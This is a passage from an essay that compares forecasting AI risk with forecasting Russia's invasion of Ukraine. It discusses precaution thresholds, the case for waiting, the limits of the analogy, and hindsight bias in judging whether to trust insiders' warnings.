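That decision also depends on a loss that nobody can estimate well. If a halt would prevent $10 trillion of damage, its threshold falls to 6%, so a 10% risk would justify it. If the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold is close to zero for almost any precaution, including precautions that conflict with one another. The rule then helps little unless the government also considers how likely each measure is to work and whether it could backfire. A halt in one country, for example, might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

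The simple rule also assumes that people must prepare now or never. If they can wait a month, learn more and prepare just as well, they should usually wait. Ukraine could not leave weeks of trench digging until the last evening. The signatories of the open letter say that society may need "the option to buy time", and the work to create that option has to be done before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

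### Where the comparison fails

Putin alone could order the invasion of Ukraine, and he could have called it off on the last night. Many companies and countries are developing AI, so one developer's change of mind would not stop it. For the same reason, forecasters could not learn as much about AI from any single secret as they could have learned about the war from Putin's order. But they have better public evidence about AI, because they can extrapolate from a series of past test scores, while there was no comparable series of Russian attacks on Kyiv.

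The invasion also had a clear date. By the morning of 24 February, people who had expected it and those who had doubted it agreed that it had happened. Forecasters may never agree on such a date for AI. One large panel of AI forecasters had to define the arrival of general AI as the point when most of its members agree that it exists. The argument over Anthropic's threshold is partly about whether something that some people are still forecasting has already happened.

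Comparing AI companies to the American intelligence agencies is also misleading, because the agencies were watching someone else's preparations while the companies are warning about their own work. That puts the companies closer to the Russian general staff. The companies know more about the work than any outside observer, but they also have products to sell and can change the outcome by changing their plans. METR's position at Anthropic is more like the agencies', except that METR needed Anthropic's permission to look.

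The most serious problem is that people chose this case because they already knew how it ended. The warnings came true, so the doubters look careless and the lesson seems to be that forecasters should trust alarms. Someone who studied only the Russian build-up of spring 2021, or the search for Iraqi weapons, could learn the opposite. Some predictions of rapid change in AI have also come too early.

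If four out of 20 serious warnings are correct, someone who believes all of them will be wrong 16 times. She still shouldn't ignore them, because a 20% chance is enough to justify any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent. But people who have prepared for several false alarms may not prepare for the next warning.

A fairer test of how far to trust insiders would list their warnings without regard to what happened next, then count how many came true. The list would include the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, which came true, and the warning about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which did not.
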